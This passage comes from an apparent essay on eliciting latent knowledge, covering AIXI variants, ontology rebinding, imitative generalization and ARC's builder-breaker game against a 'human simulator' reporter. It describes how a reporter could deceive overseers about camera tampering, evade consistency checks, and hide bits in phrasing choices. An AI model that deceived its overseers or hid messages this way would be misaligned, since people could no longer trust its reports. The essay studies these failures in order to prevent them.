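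5. If they can find a suitable predictor for every enlarged set, the process has no resting place until it has answered every case correctly.

The trouble, as with the mirror-image dog, is that extending a concept well depends on people's purposes, which labels about vaults don't reveal. The post also gives the everyday example of a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have extended the distinction in several ways, and they picked one that suited their aims.

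Commenters raised several objections to the derivation, and one showed that endless progress can be trivial. In another example from the same post, the task is to decide whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains only essays under 100,000 characters, and each round handles essays one character longer, but only if the extra character is a blank space at the end. Every round answers new cases, but the process never gets beyond ignoring blanks. The reply conceded this and suggested that the guarantee should instead be to solve some percentage of the remaining cases.

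Another commenter thought the surprising conclusion was already in step 5. That step assumes that a suitable predictor exists for *every* enlarged set, which is a strong assumption and gets stronger as more strange cases are included. I find this the most damaging of the replies.

The derivation also becomes unreliable if the guarantee is imperfect. One commenter imagined 20 switches, which have about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the process adds one setting per round and errs once in 1,024 rounds, the chance of completing all half a million rounds without an error is below 10⁻²²². Others objected that repetition can't create information, so the final result must have been available at the start. The reply was that this is true, but the rounds might just be the steps of one long calculation from the original data.

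A further suggestion was to drop the repetition and describe two situations in which the method receives the same information but the right answer to some new case differs. A safe method can't answer "yes" to that case in either situation. The reply was that this argument would also prove that nobody can learn to tell cats from dogs by example. I don't think it would, because ordinary learning isn't guaranteed never to err. A method with that guarantee can't answer "yes" when both situations are possible. The two situations might involve the same predictor and two people whose concepts agree on all the labels, so a full statement of the claim needs A(M, H).

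### Limits on length and running time

AIXI is not computable, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, which limits programs to l bits and t steps per cycle. It searches for policies that it can prove never overestimate the reward they will earn, and in each cycle it follows the one with the highest estimate. In discussions of the diamond maximizer, "AIXI-tl" usually refers to a simpler agent whose hypotheses are all the programs within such limits.

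With both limits in place, the class is finite and every run ends. A large enough computer can then answer any exact question about what happens inside a predictor during a run by carrying out the run. The trick with M_P no longer works, because P either stops within the time limit or makes no difference. The perfect inspector also becomes possible in principle, since it can try a reporter on every scene up to a given length.

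Hutter puts AIXItl's computation time per cycle on the order of t · 2ˡ, after a far longer setup. With l = 400 bits, about the length of a 50-character sentence, 2ˡ is roughly 10¹²⁰, which is also a common estimate of how many operations the observable universe could have performed since it began. A competitive method can't work through the class of computable predictors this way. It also can't count on finding a shortcut for every predictor, because someone may have obfuscated a program so that its code reveals very little about how it works.

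The limits don't define "represents" either. A computer can list every value that variable 12 ever takes, but somebody must still say what would make those values represent the diamond.

A time limit also changes which programs do the predicting. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person noted that the limit would usually exclude a literal simulation of our universe, which takes too long to run. The best remaining program might be a more efficient learner with a prior, and perhaps goals, of its own. Another replied that the limited version keeps a form of Solomonoff's guarantee. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the class by no more than that predictor's length in bits. But if that predictor is 1,000 bits long, the bound still allows enough extra error for one bad forecast on the day of the robbery.

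### Why anyone would ask for so much

Considering every computable predictor requires no assumptions about how future AI will work. Whatever developers build will run on a computer, so its predictor will be a program, and a method that handles all programs will handle that one. A researcher who had considered only the leading designs in 2003 would have left out the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) makes a similar point about AIXI, which can be expected to do well only if the true environment is among its hypotheses. That is a weak assumption because the set of hypotheses is so large.

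Like ARC's reasons for considering the worst case, this doesn't make every program equally relevant, and future predictors probably won't contain alien civilisations. Anyone who could describe the relevant programs would do better to work on them directly.

Restricting the class of models also does not necessarily restrict what they can predict. AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms, can in principle match any computable stream of inputs, because enough atoms in the right arrangement make a computer.

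## World models written in a language fixed in advance

The opposite choice is to admit only models whose parts people already know how to read. AIXI-atomic makes this choice, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that explains alignment and mathematics, works through the consequences. All of AIXI-atomic's simulated universes share one format, in which the integer 6 marks a carbon atom and each atom is followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. A carbon atom inside a diamond is therefore a 6 followed by exactly four 6s, and a few lines of code can count such entries in any hypothesis.

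The agent also needs a link between the atoms and its own inputs. Arbital supposes that each simulated universe contains one computer of unlimited power, with a webcam, and that a fixed rule converts the simulated photons that reach the webcam into webcam data. Like AIXI, the agent averages over its hypotheses, but it scores each possible action a by diamonds instead of reward:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | data) · D(h, a),

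where D(h, a) is the number of diamond-bound carbon atoms that hypothesis h predicts after action a. It then takes the action with the highest value. Since D counts atoms and not pixels, a picture of a diamond is worth nothing, which removes the problem with AIXI's webcam. One reporter also works for every model in the class, so the worst-case guarantee holds by construction.

### When the universe isn't made of atoms

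Suppose the programmers know only the physics of about 1900, patched to reproduce everything they have observed. Later the agent's instruments record results that depend on nuclear and quantum physics. No hypothesis in the fixed language describes such a universe directly. The simplest one that fits the data is an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

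AIXI-atomic would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this giant computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do in practice. A real diamond in the vault would appear in the hypothesis only as data in the computer's memory, so the counting rule would miss it. The reporter would still read the hypothesis's atoms correctly, but those would be atoms outside the computer, not the ones it was asked about.

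Adding quantum universes to the class wouldn't help by itself. If the counting rule finds no fundamental carbon atoms in them, it gives every quantum universe the same value whatever the agent does, so the agent would choose as if it had never considered those universes.

People want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to keep valuing diamonds. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes on X's value. People who valued warmth and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles should value that motion rather than conclude that nothing is warm. The rule is sensible, but it applies only once somebody knows that X consists of Y, and finding that out is the hard part of ontology identification.

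Rebinding also raises borderline cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a list of atom types that predates the neutron doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking how much chimpanzees matter once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms, it may not be able to identify any programmers.

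For the SmartVault, a change in how the predictor represents things is a bigger worry than new physics. A practical predictor would use a map with several levels, treating an airplane's wings as shapes for some purposes and as atoms for others. Arbital expects a more efficient way of representing diamonds to be found long before a discovery about what diamonds are made of, and either change can break a rule tied to the old format. A commenter on the article considers hard-coded formats a dead end and thinks the diamond example leads people toward them. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again after the physics changes. That may well be true, but a process that learns from perceptions must still avoid learning the human simulator.

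### De Blanc's method for changing models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives a concrete procedure for rebinding a utility function when both the old and the new ontology are finite-state models. In such a model, at each step, the agent takes an action, the hidden state changes, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, with one column for each starting state. A matrix A holds the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and both use the same actions and sensors.

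The programmers have defined a utility function U on the old states. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U under that distribution. He also looks for a matrix in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. The labels on the states shouldn't matter, and if the two models are identical apart from their labels, φ should simply relabel them. He chooses the pair that minimizes

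Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term. The version here follows his description in words.) Read from right to left, the product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a new state into the old model, takes action x there, and translates the result back. If the translation is good, the result matches the new model's prediction.

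To find φ and φ⁻¹, de Blanc used hill-climbing:

1. Fill both matrices with random probabilities.
2. Make a small change, and keep it if the total gets smaller.
3. Stop when no small change helps.
4. Start again from other random values, and keep the best result.

His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it senses only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

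| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Place 5 gets a utility of 1 and the rest get 0, so the agent still wants to be at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The sensor readings match, but the movements don't match perfectly. In the new model, a step to the right from place 3 leads to place 4. Translating to the old model turns new place 3 into old place 2 with probability 0.503, and the step then leads to old place 3. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ sends old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715. The translated prediction gives new place 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, about 0.36, which adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.0, to the total. Some error is unavoidable because the old model's four places can't reproduce every movement among the new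 model's five.

### Beyond a short list of states

In principle, any predictor with limited memory is a finite-state model, if we treat every possible content of its memory as a state. M₁ and M₃ then become the same model with different labels, since every arrangement of the room corresponds to one set of wave coefficients. De Blanc's requirements specify exactly the relabelling that a direct translator needs.

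De Blanc concedes that his method is intractable for large ontologies. A model with 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ states, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a φ between two such models is a matrix with about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ entries. A program with unlimited memory has no finite list of states. De Blanc leaves open how to map efficiently between larger, structured models, and how to handle continuous quantities, time steps of different lengths or replaced sensors. Even on the corridor, hill-climbing stopped at several different local optima, so a worst-case guarantee would need a better search.

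Structure alone can also fail to distinguish a real diamond from a fake. If the two look the same to every sensor and respond the same way to every action, swapping them in φ and φ⁻¹ doesn't change the total, so the method can't identify which one the owner values. But if some action replaces a real diamond with a fake and leaves a fake unchanged, swapping them does change the total, even though they look the same on camera. This is encouraging for the SmartVault, provided the old model includes the theft.

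### Transparent priors and the emulation problem

A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the giant list of states. It is a Bayes net with a copy of its nodes for each time step and arrows from one step to the next, so 300 yes-or-no facts need only 300 nodes per step. The network also shows what causes what, so a method can search it for the cause of a picture of a diamond. An arbitrary program might not contain anything that counts as a cause.

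Arbital proposes to look for a *transparent prior*. Such a prior would give weight only to hypotheses written in a language that people can search, but it could still predict any computable stream of inputs. The language might have objects, causal relations and hierarchies of categories. The hope is that the simplest model that predicts well would already contain diamond as a category, perhaps Category #803,844, in a list that people know how to find.

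The programmers would still have to pick out the right category. One way is to search by description for a thing that contains six of one component and six of another, and that bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. A program could rerun this search whenever the model changed. Another way is to show the system labelled pictures of diamonds and look for what caused them. Arbital warns that distant superintelligences could exploit this second method by simulating many copies of the AI, which would make them the most probable cause of whatever it sees. This trick is related to Christiano's argument about the universal prior.

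A more basic difficulty, the *emulation problem*, is that a model written in a language we understand can still run a program we can't interpret. Arbital raises this problem for dynamic Bayesian networks, which might have no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating some other program that does. For example, a network can simulate any predictor with limited memory by using one node for each bit of that memory and arrows that carry out the predictor's instructions. Every node has an exact meaning, such as "bit 4,017 is on", but none of those meanings is about the vault. AIXI-atomic's giant computer is the same kind of example, built from atoms instead of nodes.

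Simplicity may not protect us from this. Let c be the number of bits needed to write, in the readable language, an interpreter for ordinary programs. Any program q then has a version in that language of about ℓ(q) + c bits. Suppose that the shortest model that describes the vault directly has n bits and makes the same forecasts. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, the odds in favor of the emulation are about

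2^(n − ℓ(q) − c) to 1.

If n is 1,000,000, ℓ(q) is 900,000 and c is 10,000, the emulation is favored over the direct model by a factor of 2^90,000. More footage won't change that, because the two make identical forecasts. If n is 905,000, the direct model is favored by a factor of 2^5,000. An average-case guarantee therefore depends on whether the direct description is close to the shortest one, and nobody knows whether it is for realistic worlds.

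A worst-case guarantee must cover every world model in the class, however unlikely. The class contains an emulation of every predictor with limited memory, so fixing the language changes only how those predictors are written. A method that must interpret every member of the class therefore faces nearly the same task as one that must interpret all programs.

We can't solve this problem by choosing a language too weak to describe a computer, because the world contains computers, including the one that runs the SmartVault. A model that can't represent a laptop will forecast its screen badly. We would need a rule that lets a model represent a computer in the room but forbids it from emulating a computer that forecasts the whole room. A limit on size or running time would do this only if the readable model fits within the limit and the emulations don't.

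### Making the predictor think in human terms

Developers could require models that people can understand and use, instead of models written in a formal language. Christiano's *imitative generalization* is an attempt at this. Christiano and colleagues consider it after finding a problem with a simpler plan, in which AI assistants help people learn whatever the predictor has learned. The problem is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less compute than anything resembling science would need. In their example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could easily take much more compute to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

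Imitative generalization searches directly for the best change z to the human's world model. In symbols, it maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P_H(z) is how plausible people find the change, and P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people who accept it would give to the observation yᵢ after seeing xᵢ. Nobody could judge millions of candidates by hand, so trained networks imitate the people's judgments. If the winning change explains how transistors fail but leaves "diamond" and "robber" alone, people can use it to recognize a robbery that exploits transistors.

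Christiano's *My research methodology* describes how this could go wrong. Suppose the winning change describes the world entirely in atoms, includes a rule for reading the camera's data off them, and already predicts the footage as well as possible. Adding a statement about which atoms make up the diamond can't improve the predictions, but it makes z longer and so less plausible. If the statement lowers log P_H(z) by 500 bits, the score falls by the same amount, and the search leaves the statement out.

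Christiano noticed that this story is impossible if taken literally, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He thinks the difficulty remains, since a predictor could use concepts that are lower-level than ours, or simpler and stranger, without simulating every atom. The ARC report states the objection more generally, saying that in the worst case the best Bayes net lacks the familiar nodes. People who adopted it could predict the footage but couldn't label anything else.

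ARC doesn't consider this conclusive. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their code, we might work out which parts correspond to tables and people much faster than we could have discovered the code ourselves. The right correspondence might "click into place" once we found it. But explaining how people would recognize it for any neural net amounts to solving the original problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) tried to have a model's thoughts written in English. Its Visible Thoughts Project set out to collect text adventures in which the author records the thoughts behind each passage. In the sample, the player hears a shout, and the hidden notes record that a student named Morven has just found a zombie, which neither the player nor their companion knows. Such notes describe the state of the world behind the observations, which is what people want from a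 world model.

MIRI planned to train a language model to predict the notes from the story so far, then use both to predict the next passage. People could test whether the notes mattered by editing them and checking whether the story changed to match. The plan called for about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each, which would total some 30 million words and take 20 years of authors' combined work. The budget was $1.2 million. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that depend on humanlike thoughts, but he wanted evidence about the extent to which a model could work through readable steps. MIRI shut the project down in May 2024.

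MIRI acknowledged that the project did not constrain how the network produced its notes. Editing the notes can show that they affect the story, but not that they contain everything the network uses. A vault predictor trained this way could write "the diamond looks safe" while the rest of its computation took the theft into account.

A more elaborate design makes the predictor do part of its computation through a simulated person. The predictor starts the forecast, and an encoder writes the predictor's conclusions into the simulated person's world model. The person reasons further, a decoder passes the results back, and the predictor finishes the forecast. A garbled encoding would waste the person's reasoning time and make the forecast worse, so training should favor an encoding the person can understand. A reporter could then read the answers from the person's beliefs.

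But the encoder could also be useful by showing the simulated person what imaginary extra cameras would record. In ordinary scenes this footage helps the person reason to correct answers, so the design passes training. A theft that would also fool the imaginary cameras stays hidden, even if the predictor represents it. Replacing the simulated person with written questions and answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the wording can contain hidden information. A thousand choices between two equally natural phrasings can convey 1,000 bits that no reader would notice.

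### The cost of staying readable

All these designs change how the predictor itself works, which is a serious drawback for ARC because it asks for competitive methods. Suppose training a reporter takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's computation raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's. If a predictor restricted to human concepts needs three times the computation to forecast equally well, the total is at least 300%. In principle, an unrestricted search can always match a restricted one, because it can also select a readable predictor if that is the best one. The restriction adds no computation if human concepts are the most efficient, but the added computation has no obvious upper limit if they aren't.

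A developer could also reward the network for being easy to interpret, without prescribing the concepts it uses. The network might then develop parts that look like a diamond detector but play no role in the forecast. To prevent this, the developer needs to test whether a part has the function it appears to have, and a reliable test would already solve most of the problem.

Requiring world models to be written in a language fixed in advance has a clear justification for anyone who can accept the drawbacks. It is a decision about what to build, so it doesn't depend on a guess about what ordinary training produces, but it protects only the people who adopt it.

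### Designs with explicit world models

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 keep the world model as a separate component. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Bengio's Scientist AI as a world model that forms theories and an inference engine that uses them to answer questions with explicit uncertainty. The long-term plan is to train both from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior over theories (the probability of each theory given the evidence). *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the short-term plans use neural networks for both parts. A world model can therefore be separate without being readable. Even if every theory were a list of plain statements, people would still have to know how the inference engine interprets "the diamond is in the vault".

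Scientist AI addresses part of the human-simulator problem by how it records evidence. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The training data record that the company said this on a certain date, and whether the product *is* safe is a separate question for the predictor. Similarly, a guard's report that the diamond is there would count only as a report. This separates what was reported from what is true, which ordinary training on labels doesn't do. But it doesn't guarantee that the predictor will answer the question about the diamond from its representation of the diamond, because a good forecast of what a careful guard would report might still pass for an answer.

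The guaranteed-safe AI programme, set out by David Dalrymple and others in 2024, relies on the world model even more heavily. It combines a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that a system meets the specification within the model. *AI and World Models* proposes a similar "Engineer AI", whose proofs non-AI methods would check. It points out that any proof of safety depends on the world and so needs a world model. Even a flawless proof can fail to cover the things we care about. After the discovery of quantum physics, a proof about the number of diamonds in AIXI-atomic's best hypothesis would concern the universe outside the giant computer and leave out the vault.

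Developers can also have language models write world models as ordinary code. Its variables usually have familiar names, which makes it the most readable option in current use. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examines how to evaluate such models for games with several players and an element of chance. Many existing metrics assume there is a true model to compare them with, but realistic applications have none. Mechanical checks can test whether a model is well formed, whether its probabilities add up to one, and whether its states are reachable. A model of the SmartVault can pass all of these checks even if it leaves out the possibility of a thief, or if its variable named `diamond_present` records only what the camera shows. I expect the second mistake to be common, because the code's forecasts can be tested only against the footage.

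## Whatever training happens to produce

Developers who don't restrict how their predictor represents the world must accept whatever representation training produces. ARC's 2021 report defines its class of world models this way. Christiano and colleagues begin with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would build if they ignored the problem. It has an architecture (a network with adjustable weights θ), a loss function that scores the network's mistakes, and an optimizer that adjusts θ to reduce the loss. For the SmartVault, the loss might measure how much the predicted footage differs from the real footage.

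A solution must include a modified architecture and training procedure. The new network takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs, but can then answer a question in ordinary language. The network must answer honestly, and the method must stay competitive, "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimizer.

The class of predictors that training might produce is much smaller than the class of all programs. A network with 10¹² weights of 16 bits each has a finite number of possible settings, and training will never reach most of them. Nobody knows which settings it will reach, so ARC counts a predictor as a member unless someone can show that training won't produce it. The class should therefore shrink as people learn more about training.

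### The builder and the breaker

ARC decides what to include by playing a game in which a builder proposes methods and a breaker looks for cases where those methods fail.

1. The builder proposes a way to train a reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which consists of a predictor and a human world model.
3. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training might produce instead.
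5. The builder can argue that the case is impossible, or ask for more detail until it contradicts itself.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker needs another case. If it fails, the builder needs another method.

In one round, the builder suggests that a person should run the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't thought of. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will contradict the operator's label, and training will reject it. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses before it answers. This reporter matches the labels, but it misses an attack that relies on a property of transistors that no person understands.

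The breaker doesn't have to train the predictor in a test case or show that anyone ever will. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked Christiano how compelling a story about failure must be before he gives up on a method. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". By this standard, M₃, the predictor that stores the room as waves, belongs in the class, and a builder who wants to exclude it must explain why training couldn't produce it.

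Stories can stay vague only if the players could make them precise when asked. The game ends well if the builder has a method that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments. It is also useful if the game ends with a simple case that defeats every method anyone can think of, which Christiano calls a consolation prize.

### A predictor that the rules exclude

One of Christiano's own stories failed this test. In it, a predictor simulates every atom in the world, including those of its own computer. A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, while a petabyte of memory holds about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. A computer with that much memory couldn't store even one bit for each atom in a kilogram of its own chips, let alone simulate them exactly. The predictor is therefore not in the class, however modest the builder's other assumptions are.

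This helped the builder very little, because the milder version, with unfamiliar concepts but no exact simulation, causes the same difficulty. Nothing known about physics or machine learning rules out that version, so it stays in the class of world models a method must handle, and Christiano went back to looking for a better method.

If every method seems to fail on a case, Christiano, as the builder, may also add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the cases that violate it.

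Christiano and colleagues don't expect a mismatch as tidy as a predictor that models atoms while people think in everyday objects. If one did occur, they think people might learn the new physics by ordinary science, and the translation might be fairly easy to find. A predictor could also use higher-level concepts than people do, for example by forecasting society from principles about how ideas spread, without reference to what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy representations that people wouldn't recognize as concepts. They point to large language models, whose internal workings are only partly familiar.

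### Why the test predictor is a Bayes net

Most of ARC's test cases use a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, although no real network works quite that way. Such a predictor can still serve as a test, because nothing about a Bayes net is contradictory or physically impossible. Its reasoning is also easy to describe step by step, so the players can agree on what an honest reporter would say.

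Success on Bayes nets wouldn't establish the general claim. The breaker could respond with another kind of predictor, such as one that draws logical conclusions from a list of premises. Christiano and colleagues tried several simple alternatives and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

ARC also set aside predictors that do some learning of their own. While working out a forecast, for example, a predictor might train a small model of how the objects in the vault interact, and that model may represent facts that appear nowhere else. To answer honestly, the reporter would need to find a translator for the small model, separately for each forecast. It could instead train a small human simulator and answer from that. ARC expected any solution for such cases to build on a solution for the simpler ones, but didn't know whether these cases would contain most of the difficulty.

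One objection is that these predictors are unrealistic, and Christiano concedes that a trained network won't simply simulate physics or deduce theorems from axioms. His first reply is that powerful networks will probably still, among much else, take steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence, and modeling physics at some level of detail. A method will then have to handle those steps too.

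He also replies that messiness is unlikely to help, because he has seen no proposal that relies on it to succeed. But ARC allows that messiness could delay the failure. A method that breaks down at 10⁹ parameters for a clean Bayes net might last until 10¹² for a real network, because most of the real network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

These replies justify using simple predictors as tests. They are less convincing when a counterexample depends on several unusual features at once, because a builder might then rely on facts about which features training produces rather than on complexity. Under ARC's rule, the builder can't assume such facts without an argument, which makes sense for a worst-case guarantee. An average-case guarantee would depend on how often those features occur together.

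### Penalizing the human simulator

The direct translator and the human simulator can give identical answers throughout training, so ARC tried to separate them by how they work. In each of the following proposals, training minimizes

question-answering loss + λ · penalty,

where λ determines how much the penalty matters. If people label everything correctly, both reporters have zero loss, and the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder needs that to be the direct translator for every predictor in the class. The breaker needs only one exception.

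**Complexity.** The builder penalizes long reporters because a direct translator seems likely to be shorter than a human simulator. The simulator must contain the whole human world model and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms.

The breaker chooses a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a world that follows the rules of the Game of Life. The predictor simulates individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in large regions, and they explain the changes using a few kinds of objects, five of which correspond to exact patterns of cells. The translator must store these patterns, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. The simulator stores only the human rules for how objects behave, and its length grows more slowly.

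To see where the order changes, suppose each of the five patterns has n cells and takes one bit per cell to store, or 5n bits in total, and the human simulator takes 10,000 + 100√n bits. The square root and the numbers are only for illustration.

| Cells per object (n) | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10,316 | Translator |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 13,162 | Translator |
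| 3,117 | about 15,600 | about 15,600 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | Simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 110,000 | Simulator |

Above about 3,100 cells per object, the penalty selects the wrong reporter. The builder could train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether a glider is present. The translator would then need only n bits, while the simulator would still need the whole human model. This raises the threshold to about 26,000 cells but doesn't remove it.

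The example depends on patterns that have no shorter description, because if a short recipe generated the million-cell objects, the translator could store the recipe instead. Christiano and colleagues admit that there can't be endless layers of abstraction between people and atoms in the physical world. But they note that the insides of today's networks already look complicated enough that a translation would be long.

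When the penalty does favor the translator, the method can tolerate some mistakes in the labels. At 1,000 cells the translator is about 8,200 bits shorter than the simulator. If each human mistake puts the translator 20 bits behind the simulator, which copies the mistake, the translator keeps its advantage for up to about 400 mistakes.

The builder penalizes slow reporters, because the human simulator has to work through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed.

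A large predictor can again make the translator slower than the simulator. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the answer depends on a tenth of them, so the translator takes 10¹² steps. If the human model has 10⁸ nodes and a thousand passes through it produce a good enough answer, the simulator takes only 10¹¹ steps.

But the breaker has to assume that a thousand passes are enough. Exact reasoning in a realistic Bayes net can take exponentially long, and the translator can reuse the predictor's work. The builder might therefore look for questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's results. A question about an encrypted message that the predictor can't read wouldn't help, because both reporters would fail. ARC couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would give the translator a lasting advantage, and it found this counterexample much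 less discouraging than its earlier ones.

**Dependence on late variables.** A predictor that works forward in time represents a theft before it computes the footage that follows. The builder can penalize each reporter for its own computation and all the computation behind the variables it reads. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen at step 40, and the screen rips at step 90. The translator can answer "no" after step 40, but the simulator must wait until step 90 to find out whether viewers will notice.

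The breaker changes the order of events so that the robber takes control of the camera at step 20, without any viewer ever noticing, and decides at step 40 whether to take the diamond. After step 20, the predictor can already forecast that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will actually be safe.

A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. Training may select this shortcut if it ever helps. A reporter that uses it will answer "yes" at step 20 and miss the theft.

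A direct translator works only with the predictor it translates. For instance, it might check whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, which would mean nothing in a different network. A human simulator works with any predictor that stores the footage in the expected place, so the builder penalizes reporters that work with many predictors.

To get around this, a human simulator can include a description of the one predictor it is meant to work with. Before each answer, it checks the predictor against the description at a random spot and gives a nonsensical answer if they don't match. The disguised simulator then works with only one predictor, as the builder wanted. Its extra length is the length of the description, so the breaker needs a predictor that is very large but has a short description, such as one that applies a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

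For 10,000 cells, the table gives 50,000 bits for the translator and 20,000 for the plain simulator. If the predictor's description takes 5,000 bits, the disguised simulator takes 25,000, which is fewer than the translator. If the description takes 40,000 bits, the disguised simulator takes 60,000, which is more than the translator.

Which of these is more realistic depends partly on the starting conditions. A predictor of the real world must represent the laws of physics, the fact that rooms often contain people, and how people behave. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, since a human simulator captures the human part of the predictor just as well as a translator does, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

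The builder can also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many scenes. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Some plans repeatedly access one memory location, which can corrupt the camera. With such a plan, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defense 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People notice the memory access but don't see why it matters, and they consider tampering and a successful defense equally unlikely.

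When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator attributes this to tampering and to a safe diamond equally often. Over many scenes it reports tampering in 25% and a safe diamond in 25%, but almost never both, whereas independent reports would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, which is the rate expected by chance. The simulator's reports coincide suspiciously rarely because of how it explains the footage, and the builder can penalize this pattern.

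A more elaborate simulator could search for pairs of answers that will fail such a check and adjust them. To do so, it has to compute the direction in which people's expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times for this would be slow, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take far less compute than one pass through the predictor.

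Christiano and colleagues suspect there is always some way to cheat, because several stories can usually pass the same checks, though they call this argument very far from watertight.

Although none of these penalties works in the worst case, ARC would use several of them in practice. It would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. If a reporter gives a frightening answer that no person would have given, it is probably not imitating people, so its answer deserves attention even when most other reporters disagree.

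The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hoped to distinguish reporters by the *reasons* for their consistency. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) considers a predictor with a detailed model of physics, in which a diamond is a stable pattern of atoms. ARC didn't expect anyone to prove from the weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. It hoped a weaker kind of explanation was possible but had no adequate definition of one.

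### All the difficulties in one predictor

A builder might hope to combine the penalties, since each of these predictors defeats only some of them. ARC anticipated this in early 2022, when its *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to play the builder against a single test case with nine features. In that case, the predictor is much larger than the human model, but its description is shorter. The translation between them is very long, and each human concept depends on a fixed share of the predictor's nodes. Good inference in the human model is easy, and the predictor can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.

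The remaining features concern the robbery. The predictor predicts tampering that looks innocent to people, that no later action reveals, and that has nothing recognizable in common with tampering people can detect. A new method had to work despite all these features, or its inventor had to show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other.

Some of the features seem to conflict. If the predictor and the human model both have short descriptions, and a short rule finds the right translation, then the translation can also be described briefly by specifying the two models and the rule. The translation can be long only if no short rule exists, or if the penalty ignores descriptions that take a lot of computation to unpack.

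Christiano and colleagues consider a method that would exploit this. Suppose the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks. The reporter would store a few facts about diamonds (they are rare, hard and sparkly, and occur in the Earth's mantle) and search for an arrangement of quarks that fits them, rather than store the arrangement itself. But a human simulator also fits everything people believe about diamonds, so the reporter must limit its search to a set of functions that excludes the simulator. Nobody has shown that such a set has a simple description. The builder therefore has a promising argument against the test case, but no proof that the case is impossible.

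### What the predictor has to know

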